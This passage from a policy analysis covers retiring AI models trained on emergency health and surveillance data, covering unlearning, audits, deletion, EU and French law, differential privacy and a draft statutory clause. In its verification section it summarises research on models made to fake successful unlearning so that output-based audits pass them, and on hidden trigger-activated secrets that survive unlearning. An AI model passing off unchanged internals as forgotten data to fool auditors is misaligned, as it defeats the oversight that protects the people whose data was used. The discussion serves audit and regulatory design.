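Suppose the university applies one of the approximate unlearning methods to WardCast and the regulator repeats the marker test. The match rate falls from 53 per cent to 50.2 per cent, or 5,020 people out of 10,000. This is only 0.4 standard errors above chance, which is consistent with the records being gone. It is also consistent with a true match rate of 51 per cent, because 5,020 is only 1.6 standard errors below the 5,100 matches expected at that rate. The regulator would need to test 360,000 people to detect a true rate of 50.5 per cent at six standard errors.

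A larger test would still measure only the letters. Unlearning could remove a weakly memorised letter and leave a strongly memorised diagnosis. Unlearning can also go too far. If only 4,500 people match, the result is ten standard errors below chance. The model would then still leak the letters, because anyone who always picks the letter to which it assigns the lower probability will be right 55 per cent of the time.

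A test can also miss information that a model still holds. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a secret that a model would produce after a particular trigger, together with an ordinary copy. They applied an unlearning method until a standard check indicated that the model had forgotten the content, but the trigger still produced the secret every time. Fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights can also bring back data that seemed to be gone after unlearning, so the regulator should repeat its test after each.

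A dishonest developer can deliberately fool the tests. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) made models give answers that looked like successful unlearning while their internal representations stayed the same. Checks based on outputs accepted about 97 per cent of these models. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) add that a model may pass one test and fail another, so a developer can publish the result it prefers.

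Research in 2026 has therefore moved towards giving auditors more access. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks checks of a model's answers as the weakest kind of assurance and compares access to its internals with reading a program's source code. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on forgetting, usefulness, resistance to membership tests, and whether an auditor could tell the forgotten records from the retained ones. None did well on all four. The paper proposes building a signal into the model that auditors can detect but ordinary users cannot, since users could otherwise use it to identify the people who had asked for deletion.

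*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) tests unlearning methods rather than individual models. The auditor repeatedly trains a model on data that includes randomly chosen batches, unlearns those batches, and tries to guess from the resulting model which ones they were. The more often it guesses correctly, the larger ε, the tolerance in the definition of approximate unlearning, must be. Methods with mathematical guarantees passed. For several methods without guarantees, including gradient ascent, ε had to be at least 50 or 60 in many tests. At 50, an outcome could be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, which is no protection. The audit can refute a developer's claim, but a method that passes may still fail against a better auditor.

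Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the internal signals of the original and unlearned models. If the signals change much more for the forgotten records than for similar retained ones, the auditor has evidence that the unlearning affected those records in particular. In their tests on image models, this method gave the right verdict in 95 to 99 per cent of cases and rejected more than 99 per cent of the deceptive models. But the auditor must be able to run the original model, so the agency has to keep it until the check is over. The agency must then delete it, and the regulator must again rely on inventories, logs and sworn statements to confirm the deletion.

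## Choosing what to do with the model

The holder of a model trained on emergency data has six options. It can delete the model, retrain it without the emergency data, apply an approximate unlearning method, confine the model to its original purpose, seek new authority from lawmakers or from the people whose data was used, or hand a sealed copy to an independent body. Some of these can be combined. For example, an agency can delete every working copy and still seal one for the courts.

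### The options compared

| Option | Privacy: can anyone recover facts about individuals? | Capability: does the holder keep the power it gained? | Accountability: can a court or historian examine the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | No, if no copy survives | No | No |
| Retrain without the emergency data | Not from the removed records | Only what the other data can teach | Only the new model |
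| Unlearn approximately | Less easily, but details may return after fine-tuning | Mostly yes | Yes, but the altered model is poor evidence of the original |
| Confine to the original purpose | Only people with access to the model | Yes, for that purpose | Yes |
| Authorise anew | As before | Yes, openly | Yes |
| Seal a copy | Only the custodian | Not while the copy stays sealed | Yes |

Deletion, which looks like the strongest option, depends on finding every copy of the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares destroying a model with forbidding its use. The FTC imposed both on Rite Aid, giving it 45 days to delete its face recognition models and banning it from using such systems in its shops for five years. A ban also covers any copy that the deletion missed. Outsiders can't readily confirm that a company has deleted a model, so a deletion order rests on the company's sworn statement.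 In a hospital, a ban might be easier to check, because staff would notice if WardCast's scores were still on their screens.

Storing a model for possible reuse is different from sealing it. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright, points out that destroying a model adds little to a permanent ban on its use, except that destruction is irreversible, and that it wastes the computing used to train the model. An owner could instead store the model until the law changes or the rights holders agree to a licence. With emergency data, that would undermine the promise to retire the data, because the agency would have a reason to lobby for a rule change. A sealed copy avoids this only if the custodian has no use for the model and the agency cannot get it back.

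Confinement suits a model that can stay in one place. According to slides by Ellershaw and colleagues, Foresight and its predictions are restricted to the secure data environment and to the agreement that covers the records. Luc Rocher, quoted by ZME Science, also thinks that such models should remain under strict NHS control. medConfidential wants researchers to test models inside the environment and take out only what they learn. Its example is the RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments, which found that the drug dexamethasone helped certain groups of patients. Other doctors can challenge a finding like that, but they can do little with a file of 243 million numbers. A model confined to one purpose, such as making predictions about Covid-19, has no use left once nobody needs those predictions.

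New authority can come from a law or a ministerial order. In England the health secretary has twice extended the use of GP data this way, and doctors' representatives reacted differently each time. Before the 2026 Directions, they warned that repurposing the pandemic dataset without asking patients could damage fragile trust, according to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). The health department replied that it would share data only with explicit consent. The other extension opened OpenSAFELY, an Oxford platform that researchers had used to study Covid-19, to other research. The BMA fully supported this, according to Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*. One likely reason is that researchers on OpenSAFELY analyse the records without receiving them.

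Seeking consent after a model has been trained leads to retraining unless everyone agrees. If NHS England asked all 57 million people in Foresight's training data and 60 per cent agreed, the weights would still contain the influence of the 22.8 million who refused or did not answer. NHS England would have to train a new model on data from the 34.2 million who agreed.

### A model trained only on emergency data

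Foresight is the simplest case technically, because the model seems never to have left NHS England's environment. Training it took eight graphics processors (GPUs) four days, or 768 GPU-hours. At an assumed £2 per GPU-hour, a complete training run costs about £1,500.

Data for retraining is hard to find. Ellershaw and colleagues mark their whole dataset, not only the GP records, as available for Covid-19 research only. If Foresight counts as Covid-19 research, it can stay where it is, confined to that purpose. If it doesn't, the team had no permission to use any of the records for it, and none of them can be used for retraining. NHS England also holds hospital records for other purposes, so a team could apply to build a general model from those, but that would be a new project and need its own approval.

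The low cost of training also weakens the case for keeping the weights in reserve. While NHS England still lawfully holds the records, deleting Foresight is close to reversible. If Parliament decided next year that the NHS should have such a model, researchers could rebuild it in four days for about £1,500. Keeping the weights would save that expense but leave patients unsure why the NHS still had them. This argument fails once the NHS deletes the records, because the patterns then survive only in the weights.

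An inquiry into the project would need the weights the researchers trained in 2025, because a rebuilt model would have different ones. It would be sensible to run the memorisation tests while the records still exist, and then ask NHS England's independent advisers to decide whether the project is Covid-19 research. If they decide it is, researchers could resume using the model until a fixed end date. Otherwise, NHS England could delete the working copies and give one sealed copy to a body that had no part in approving the project. Either outcome would be better than the present pause, which gives patients no benefit from the model and no assurance that it is gone.

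### A general model with a small share of emergency data

Retraining becomes expensive when the emergency data is a small part of a much larger training set. For example, a health ministry might have to withdraw the epidemic records of two million people after spending £5 million to train a general medical model on 500 billion words. Those records supplied 10 billion of the words, or 2 per cent.

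| Route | Approximate cost | What the ministry can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the other 98 per cent | £4.9 million | The new model owes nothing to the epidemic records |
| Unlearn, then distil into a damaged copy | £2.9 to £3.9 million | In tests, resisted recovery about as well as a model trained without the data |
| Approximate unlearning only | £50,000 to £420,000 | The model no longer shows the data in ordinary use |
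| Go back to a checkpoint from before the records came in | £400,000, if they came in during the last tenth of training | The same as retraining, for these records |
| Drop a separately trained part | Almost nothing | The remaining parts never used the records |

The second and third rows apply ratios from experiments on much smaller models, so the true costs could be quite different. In the fourth row, the ministry repeats the last 50 billion words of training without the 10 billion from the epidemic, which costs 40/500 of the original training cost. It can do this only if its developers added the records late and kept the checkpoint from before those 50 billion words. The last row applies only if the developers trained the model in shards. They can then discard a whole shard at essentially no cost, as *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) points out, but sharding would have made the model less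 accurate from the start.

*Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) discusses people who want false statements about them removed from chatbots. It suggests that regulators could weigh the severity of the harm against the cost of the remedy, including the environmental cost of retraining, and cites a proposal to accept approximate unlearning where complete deletion is not possible. The argument is reasonable for a single complaint, since few regulators would make the ministry spend £4.9 million because one patient objected. It is weaker for retiring emergency data, because that is one decision for everyone in the dataset, and £4.9 million shared among two million people is £2.45 each.

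The choice also depends on who has the weights. People have recovered "forgotten" data mostly by fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights, which they can't do if they can only type questions into a website. If a ministry keeps the weights private, approximate unlearning may protect patients well enough for a year or so.

The ministry may need an interim measure for only a year, because developers regularly replace general models with newer ones, and leaving 2 per cent of the data out of the next training run costs nothing extra. It could unlearn the records now, restrict access to the weights, and delete the old model when its replacement is ready. It would have to ensure that the developers did not start from the old weights or train on the old model's answers, because either could carry the influence of the epidemic records into the new model.

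### A model held by a security service

At a security service, the same people hold the records, the model and the evidence about both. Unit 8200's language model is the best-documented example, and nearly everything known about it comes from one investigation. +972 Magazine reported in March 2025 that the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly by monitoring Palestinians. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had begun using the model.

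The unit had first asked OpenAI for direct access to its model, and OpenAI refused. Existing models also handled the formal Arabic of newspapers much better than the spoken dialects, which have few transcripts online, so even the most ordinary calls were valuable. One security source gave the example of somebody phoning to say they were waiting outside the school, and called such conversations "gold" for training. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, the officer who presented himself as the project's leader, said in a public lecture that the team wanted all the Arabic data Israel had ever had.

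The sources expected the model to answer questions about particular people. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, suggested that such a system could tell an officer whether two people had ever met. To answer reliably, it would probably have to search the stored conversations, since a model's weights can hold only a small part of 100 billion words. Deleting the archive would therefore remove much of this ability, but the model would keep its command of spoken Palestinian Arabic, which the unit could use to process new calls.

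The model may also have legitimate uses. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the investigation that such tools might let analysts detect threats that people would miss, but might also draw false connections with serious consequences. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit had taken highly personal information from people not suspected of any crime to build a tool that could later help establish suspicion. The army did not answer specific questions, but said that professionals oversee any use of such technology to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

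Most of the six options do very little here. Confining use to the original purpose changes nothing when that purpose is intelligence. One intelligence source said of data on this scale that "you can direct it toward any purpose you choose". Approximate unlearning might stop the model from repeating a private call, but Campbell objects to the tool itself. Retraining without the interceptions would remove most of the dialect that the unit built the model to understand. Deleting the model is the only option that would serve the capability aim, and only Israel's government, parliament or courts could order it. Palestinians can petition Israel's Supreme Court, but they would have trouble proving that the unit held their calls. Americans who sued over the NSA programme had the same difficulty.

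Foreign authorities can reach only Unit 8200's suppliers. In 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call revealed that the unit had stored a huge archive of intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud. Sources placed it in a data centre in the Netherlands, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Microsoft ordered an outside inquiry and in September cancelled the unit's access to some storage and AI services. That December the activist group Eko complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Al-Monitor (2025) quotes Eko's claim that Microsoft whistleblowers had described a rapid transfer of "vast quantities" of surveillance data after the Guardian's report.

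The Irish Council for Civil Liberties similarly alleged that Microsoft had helped Israel's defence ministry move the data out of Europe and opened its investigation only after European authorities could no longer seize or audit it (The Irish Times, 2025). These are campaigners' claims, and a cloud customer can ordinarily move its own data without asking. Either way, the regulator's power depended on where the data was, and the data moved within weeks. In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its security clients and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *After the storm over the IDF and 8200* on the Israeli news site ynet (Edelson, 2026).

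None of this affects the language model. Goshen explained that a security agency has to run AI on an internal system with no connection to other networks, so no supplier could switch the model off or see whether the unit had deleted it. Outsiders would have to rely on insiders to tell them, which is also how they first learned of the model.

A sealed copy would be useful even to the unit's defenders. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan, is on trial in the United States, accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported in October 2026 that he had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings, and that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the prosecution's case. If a neutral custodian had held the originals, either side could have had them checked. But it is hard to imagine a custodian whom both Israelis and Palestinians would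 trust with 100 billion words of private conversation.

### Weights that nobody can recall

If a developer has published a model's weights, or somebody has distilled the model without keeping a list of copies, the holder can delete its own copy but not the others. Deleting the original then does almost nothing to protect privacy or limit use of the model's capabilities, and it destroys the best way to find out what has leaked.

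The holder should keep the original model long enough to test it against the training records. If the tests show that WardCast can reproduce the results of 40 people, the agency can warn those 40, provided it still has the records and a key to the codes. A copy of the published weights potentially exposes more than a distilled model, because it contains everything the original memorised, while a distilled model can have learned only what the original revealed in its answers. A distilled model is more of a problem for the capability aim, since it may predict nearly as well as WardCast.

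A ban on use still works against some holders. A hospital that knows a model's origin can stop using it, and a regulator can punish a hospital that doesn't. The ban will not affect an anonymous user abroad, so it mainly stops the government and its partners from benefiting from the model.

### Arguments over keeping a useful model

The usual first argument for keeping a model like Foresight is that it might help patients. Lucy Chappell, the health department's chief scientific adviser, said in the announcement published by NIHR UCLH BRC that the study could allow earlier diagnosis and treatment. If she is right, deleting the model will cause some people to fall ill or die, although nobody will be able to identify them. Another argument is that keeping the model could help the NHS stay independent. Real World Data Science's *NHS foundation AI* (2025) cites a 2023 review that found more than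 80 foundation models for healthcare, and mentions a concern that the NHS may one day find it cheaper to pay for somebody else's model than to train its own.

The benefits remain hypothetical. Foresight's team had released no results when NHS England paused the project, and medConfidential concludes that the model has helped no doctors or planners. The researchers can fairly answer that a paused project cannot produce evidence, but they have not applied to restart it. The complaint about waste is also weak because the computing cost £1,500, though it would be stronger for the ministry's £5 million model.

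Cathie Sudlow, formerly HDR UK's chief scientist, told a parliamentary committee that emergency legislation had improved access to linked data, and that several of these improvements had since been withdrawn despite clear benefits. She said similar access could help with heart disease, stroke, cancer and dementia, which one might also call epidemics. medConfidential replied that these conditions deserve research but are not emergencies, and that any schoolchild in April 2020 could have explained why things were different then.

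They disagree about what justifies an emergency power. Sudlow has a point if the justification is the amount of suffering, because heart disease kills people every year and the power would never need to lapse. But if the justification is the lack of time to ask permission, it ends when there is time to ask, however serious the disease. The promises of 2020 fit the second view better, since officials told practices that the data was for the pandemic, not for every illness that matters as much.

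Another argument for taking the model away is that it discourages later teams from training without approval. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues, about copyright, that a company that only has to delete its source files can keep the benefit of a violation permanently. For example, a research team might have a 50 per cent chance of approval if it asks, but also be able to train without asking. If the worst penalty is deleting the files, a team that doesn't ask always keeps its model. If the regulator also takes the model, and discovers 60 per cent of such cases, that team keeps its model only 40 per cent of the time and would do better to ask.

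The deterrence argument fits companies better than Foresight. The researchers had approval from the data science centre's board, and a penalty cannot deter people who think they have permission. A penalty might still make the institutions that grant permission more careful. For Foresight, it matters more whether patients and doctors will cooperate next time.

The survey evidence suggests that people took the time limit seriously. In a poll by the National Data Guardian, England's official adviser on the use of health data, three quarters of respondents were happy with data sharing in an emergency such as Covid-19, and 70 per cent thought it should afterwards go back to how it was before, according to the New Statesman, so at least 45 per cent held both views. Citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence before reaching a view, came to a similar conclusion. One of the red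 lines in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *The rule of trust* (2022) was that measures accepted exceptionally and temporarily should not continue after the pandemic.

Laverty and colleagues (2024) note that officials consulted few people before the 2020 notice that widened the sharing of confidential patient information, and that three citizens' juries considered the question only a year later. The surveys and juries were about sharing data, not about keeping a model after the sharing stops. Someone who wanted the old rules back might object strongly to the NHS keeping a model that reveals nothing about them, or might not mind.

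What people do can differ from what they tell pollsters. Very few Singaporeans left TraceTogether after the government admitted that the police could use its data. In Scotland, by contrast, the government asked more than 130,000 schoolchildren about their health, families and sexual experiences, and half of the country's 32 councils pulled out over consent and anonymity, according to medConfidential. Pupils in the remaining areas were told that their answers would not be shared, but the data was later advertised to outside researchers. After an outcry the government deleted the data, so researchers lost the answers already collected, in addition to those they never got from the 16 councils that withdrew.

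## Rules to write before the next emergency

Legislatures often write emergency data laws in a hurry. Australia and Singapore did so for contact tracing, and neither law mentioned trained models. Lawmakers have more time between emergencies, and three recent European laws show the progress they have made on this problem.

### The EU Data Act

Article 14 of the Data Act, a 2023 EU regulation, lets a public body require a company to hand over data if it can show an "exceptional need" for it (the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces the article). The main example is a public emergency. In an epidemic, a health agency might demand a phone company's records of its customers' movements.

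According to *Art. 19 Data Act*, DATUREX's annotated copy of Article 19, the agency may not use the data in a way incompatible with the purpose it stated. It must erase the data as soon as that purpose no longer requires it, and tell the phone company that it has done so.

The deletion duty covers "the data", which most naturally means what the company handed over. If the agency has trained a model on the movement data to predict where infections will spread, it can erase that data, notify the company and keep the model's weights. A lawyer could object that running the model still uses the data, so the purpose limit should apply. If that argument failed, the agency could keep the model unless it contained personal data.

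According to DATUREX's commentary, the agency may not use the data to develop products that compete with the phone company's own. Article 19 has no matching rule to protect the company's customers from a model trained on their data. DATUREX's *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, lets the agency use the data for other purposes, or keep it longer, if the company agrees. The customers have no say in that agreement, though they keep their ordinary data protection rights.

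The European Commission proposed amending the Act in late 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, and the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) has marked the proposed changes on the original text. Extending Article 19 to cover models would take one added line.

### Data in AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. The European Commission's *Recital 140* explains that the Act gives developers a legal basis to reuse personal data collected for other purposes when building certain systems in the public interest. Public health is one of the permitted fields, so emergency medical records could be reused in a sandbox.

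Under the European Commission's *Article 59*, developers must delete personal data when they leave the sandbox or when the data's retention period ends. They may not share personal data created in the sandbox with anyone outside it. But companies join a sandbox to leave with a finished product, so the model normally leaves the sandbox just as the data is deleted.

Whether the model may leave the sandbox depends on the dispute over weights described earlier. If it has memorised patients' records, its weights are arguably personal data created in the sandbox and have to stay there. If it has not, the company can sell it. Article 59 contains no test for memorisation, and the company has an obvious interest in finding none. The Commission's draft rules for running sandboxes, on which the EDPS (2026) commented in March, would have a data protection authority supervise any training on personal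 data. That authority could insist on a memorisation test while the records still exist.

### France's experiment with algorithmic cameras

French lawmakers wrote a rule for training data. *LOI no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), passed for the 2024 Olympics, allowed software to analyse images from street cameras and drones at large sporting and cultural events. The software could only look for predetermined events, such as a crowd surge, and alert staff. The law banned facial recognition. It called the scheme an experiment and ended it on 31 March 2025. The Games were not an emergency, but the threat of terrorism justified the exception, and the law has many of the provisions an emergency law needs.

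The state could use a sample of the images to train the software. It could keep each image for this purpose for at most 12 months and had to destroy them all when the experiment ended. Lawmakers also considered a shorter limit and a longer one. According to the note on a 2023 amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the draft allowed training only during the images' normal storage period, one month for fixed cameras and seven days for drones. The amendment would have allowed it until the experiment ended.

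The law has no rule on what happens to the trained software. The state could develop, commission or buy it, and a company that supplied it did not have to remove what the software had learned from the images. In another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, left-wing deputies proposed destroying all the collected data on the day the experiment ended. The amendment did not become law, and it would not have covered the software either.

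In March 2023 the deputy Ugo Bernalicis tried to rule out any extension. He reminded colleagues of the "black boxes", algorithms that scan connection data for signs of terrorism, which had also begun as an experiment. He said that when reviews found they had achieved nothing operationally, the response was that they needed more intrusive data (Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 23 mars 2023* (2023)). The final law did not ban extensions.

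Parliament first tried to extend the experiment in a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had nothing to do with the original bill, according to La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group. The experiment had already expired, so the state had to destroy the training images.

Parliament revived it in 2026. The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, in the version the Assemblée nationale adopted in February, moved the end date to 31 December 2027 and required an evaluation by 30 September 2027 from a committee with an independent chair. The bill became law in March. Four months later, the Assemblée nationale adopted a public order law known as RIPOST, which moved the end date to 31 December 2030 and the evaluation to 2030. The Constitutional Council upheld almost all of the law, according to La Quadrature du Net's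 *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026).

Supporters of an extension had a reasonable argument, but it sets no end point, since inconclusive results would justify more time and good results would justify keeping the system. One speaker said in a December 2025 committee meeting, reported by the Assemblée nationale, that the evaluations of the 2024 experiment were inconclusive partly because the organisers had too little time. The government added in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026) that the purposes would stay the same and that using the software in more varied places would teach evaluators more.

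RIPOST also extended the software from events to any public place that the interior minister lists as exposed to serious risk. If the risk is permanent, the software is permitted for as long as the cameras are. La Quadrature du Net points out that officials had already judged Taylor Swift concerts risky enough to qualify. A separate bill, adopted by the Assemblée nationale, would allow similar software in shops to prevent theft.

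RIPOST left the rule on training images unchanged. The last images are now due for destruction almost six years later than lawmakers first planned, but the 12-month limit still applies, so the state must destroy an image from June 2026 by June 2027. A deadline that runs from the day of collection holds up better when a programme is extended than one tied to the programme's end. The software has neither kind of deadline, so when the experiment resumed in 2026, the law did not prevent the state from using software trained on images that it should have destroyed a year earlier.

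| | Data Act, Article 19 | AI Act, Article 59 | French law of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | Erase once the purpose no longer requires them | Delete on leaving the sandbox or at the end of the retention period | Destroy training images within 12 months, and all at the end |
| Derived data | No rule | Personal data may not leave the sandbox | No rule |
| Weights and checkpoints | No rule | Only if they are personal data | No rule |
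| Successor models | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Who checks | Data protection authorities, for personal data | The authorities supervising the sandbox | CNIL, the French data protection authority |
| If nobody acts | The agency keeps the data until it decides the need has ended | The duty applies when participation ends | The power lapses on a fixed date |

A later parliament can always change the law, but a short deadline can ensure that the data is deleted first. EU lawmakers changed Europol's rules before its deadline for erasing old data, whereas Australia emptied its central store in 45 days. After that, a new law could have restarted collection but not recovered the old records.

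### Models built for removal

Developers can make a model easy to retire if they plan for it before training. They can train a base model on ordinary records, freeze its weights, and put everything the model learns from emergency data into a separate module. If WardCast had 55 million weights trained on ordinary hospital records and 5 million in an epidemic module, the university could retire the epidemic data by deleting a 20-megabyte file and its copies. Giving the emergency data its own shard would have the same effect.

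The separation ends if the developers later adjust the base and the module together, or train a new base on the combined model's answers, because the epidemic records then influence the base too. Like sharding, the method may also reduce accuracy somewhat.

A secure data environment can enforce the registration of models. The software that assigns graphics processors to jobs can refuse any training run without a register number, and record the input files and a hash of every checkpoint. Hospitals can send a patient's details to the environment and receive a score, so the model's weights never have to leave. Staff could also use the log of these requests to identify a user who had sent enough of them to train a copy of the model from its answers. However, a hospital gets no scores when the connection fails.

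If a regulator is to use random markers later, an independent body has to add them before training starts.

### Differential privacy

Developers can also limit in advance how much a model learns about any individual. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's records make little difference to the result of a computation. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one person, and T any set of possible models. Training is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and T,

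Pr[model trained on D is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained on D′ is in T] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The inequality has the same form as the definition of approximate unlearning, and smaller values of ε and δ again give stronger protection. If a model has this guarantee and one person asks for removal, leaving the model alone already meets that definition, with the same ε and δ.

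At each training step, the usual method caps the change that any one patient can cause, then adds random noise to the total. In the hospital's batch of two, patient A's change was 2 and patient B's was 12. With a cap of 4, B's change counts as 4 and the total is 6. If the noise is typically about 4 in size, nobody can reliably tell from the result whether B was in the batch.

If a batch has 10,000 patients and their capped changes average 3, the changes total 30,000 and the noise is still about 4. The noise hides any one patient but hardly affects what the model learns from all of them. It affects rare patterns most, because the changes from two or three patients are hard to distinguish from noise.

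A law that relies on differential privacy must state whether the guarantee covers a person's whole history or a single record, because some developers protect only single records. If the guarantee covered one event with ε = 0.1, the value for a history of 140 events, the average in Foresight's data, would be 140 × 0.1 = 14. A given output could then be up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely with that person's data as without it, a limit too weak to protect anyone.

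Groups of people weaken the guarantee in the same way. For k people, ε becomes k × ε, and δ grows even faster. With ε = 0.1 for each person, and ignoring δ, the limits are:

| People removed | k × ε | How much more likely an outcome may be with their data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 10 | 22,000 times |
| 1.9 million | 190,000 | No meaningful limit |

These are upper limits, and the real difference may be much smaller. But adding noise cannot fix the last row. To bring k × ε down to 1 for all 1.9 million people in WardCast's training set, ε would have to be about 0.0000005 per person. The model would then be nearly identical to one trained on none of them, and it could not forecast who needs a bed. Any model that learned something useful from the epidemic data therefore still depends on the population the data came from. Differential privacy serves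 the privacy aim of unwinding, but a law that accepted it in place of deletion would let the agency keep the capability it gained from the data.

### A draft clause

This clause could form part of any law that permits emergency collection.

| Draft wording | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1. "Emergency data" means the records that the agency collects under this Act, all copies, and anything computed from them, including linked tables, synthetic records, model weights, checkpoints, and models built from those weights or trained on their answers. Counts that identify nobody are exempt. | The Australian and Singaporean tracing laws did not mention models. |
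| 2. Nobody may train a model on emergency data outside the secure data environment, or before entering the model in a public register. | Doctors' representatives learned of Foresight only after the researchers had trained it. |
| 3. Developers must keep whatever a model learns from emergency data in a part that they can delete without changing the rest. | Foresight has no earlier version free of patient data. |
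| 4. An independent body must add random markers before training, and test each model for memorisation before the agency deletes the records. | Nobody has published a memorisation test of Foresight. |
| 5. Every six months, the agency must publish how many cases the data helped to find and how many would have been missed without it. | Singapore's health ministry could not answer these questions about TraceTogether. |
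| 6. The agency must delete each original record within 12 months of collection. The power ends one year after this Act takes effect. Within 30 days of that date, the agency must delete all remaining emergency data, without waiting for an order. | Foresight has been paused since June 2025 without a decision to approve or retire it. |
| 7. Only a new Act may extend the power, after the regulator has published an evaluation. An extension does not cover data that the agency already holds. | France extended its camera experiment before the evaluation, and EU lawmakers changed Europol's rules retroactively. |
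| 8. Before deleting a model, the agency must give a sealed copy, with its software and register entry, to an independent archive for use by courts and inquiries. The archive must publish its catalogue. The agency may not take the copy back. | The NSA kept the evidence in lawsuits against itself, and the catalogue of Greece's surviving police files is secret. |
| 9. The regulator must inspect the systems of the agency and of everyone who received emergency data, and publish its findings. Anyone whose records the agency collected may ask a court to enforce this clause. | Australia's check on deletion covered only the central store, and the EDPS could not challenge the Europol amendment in court. |
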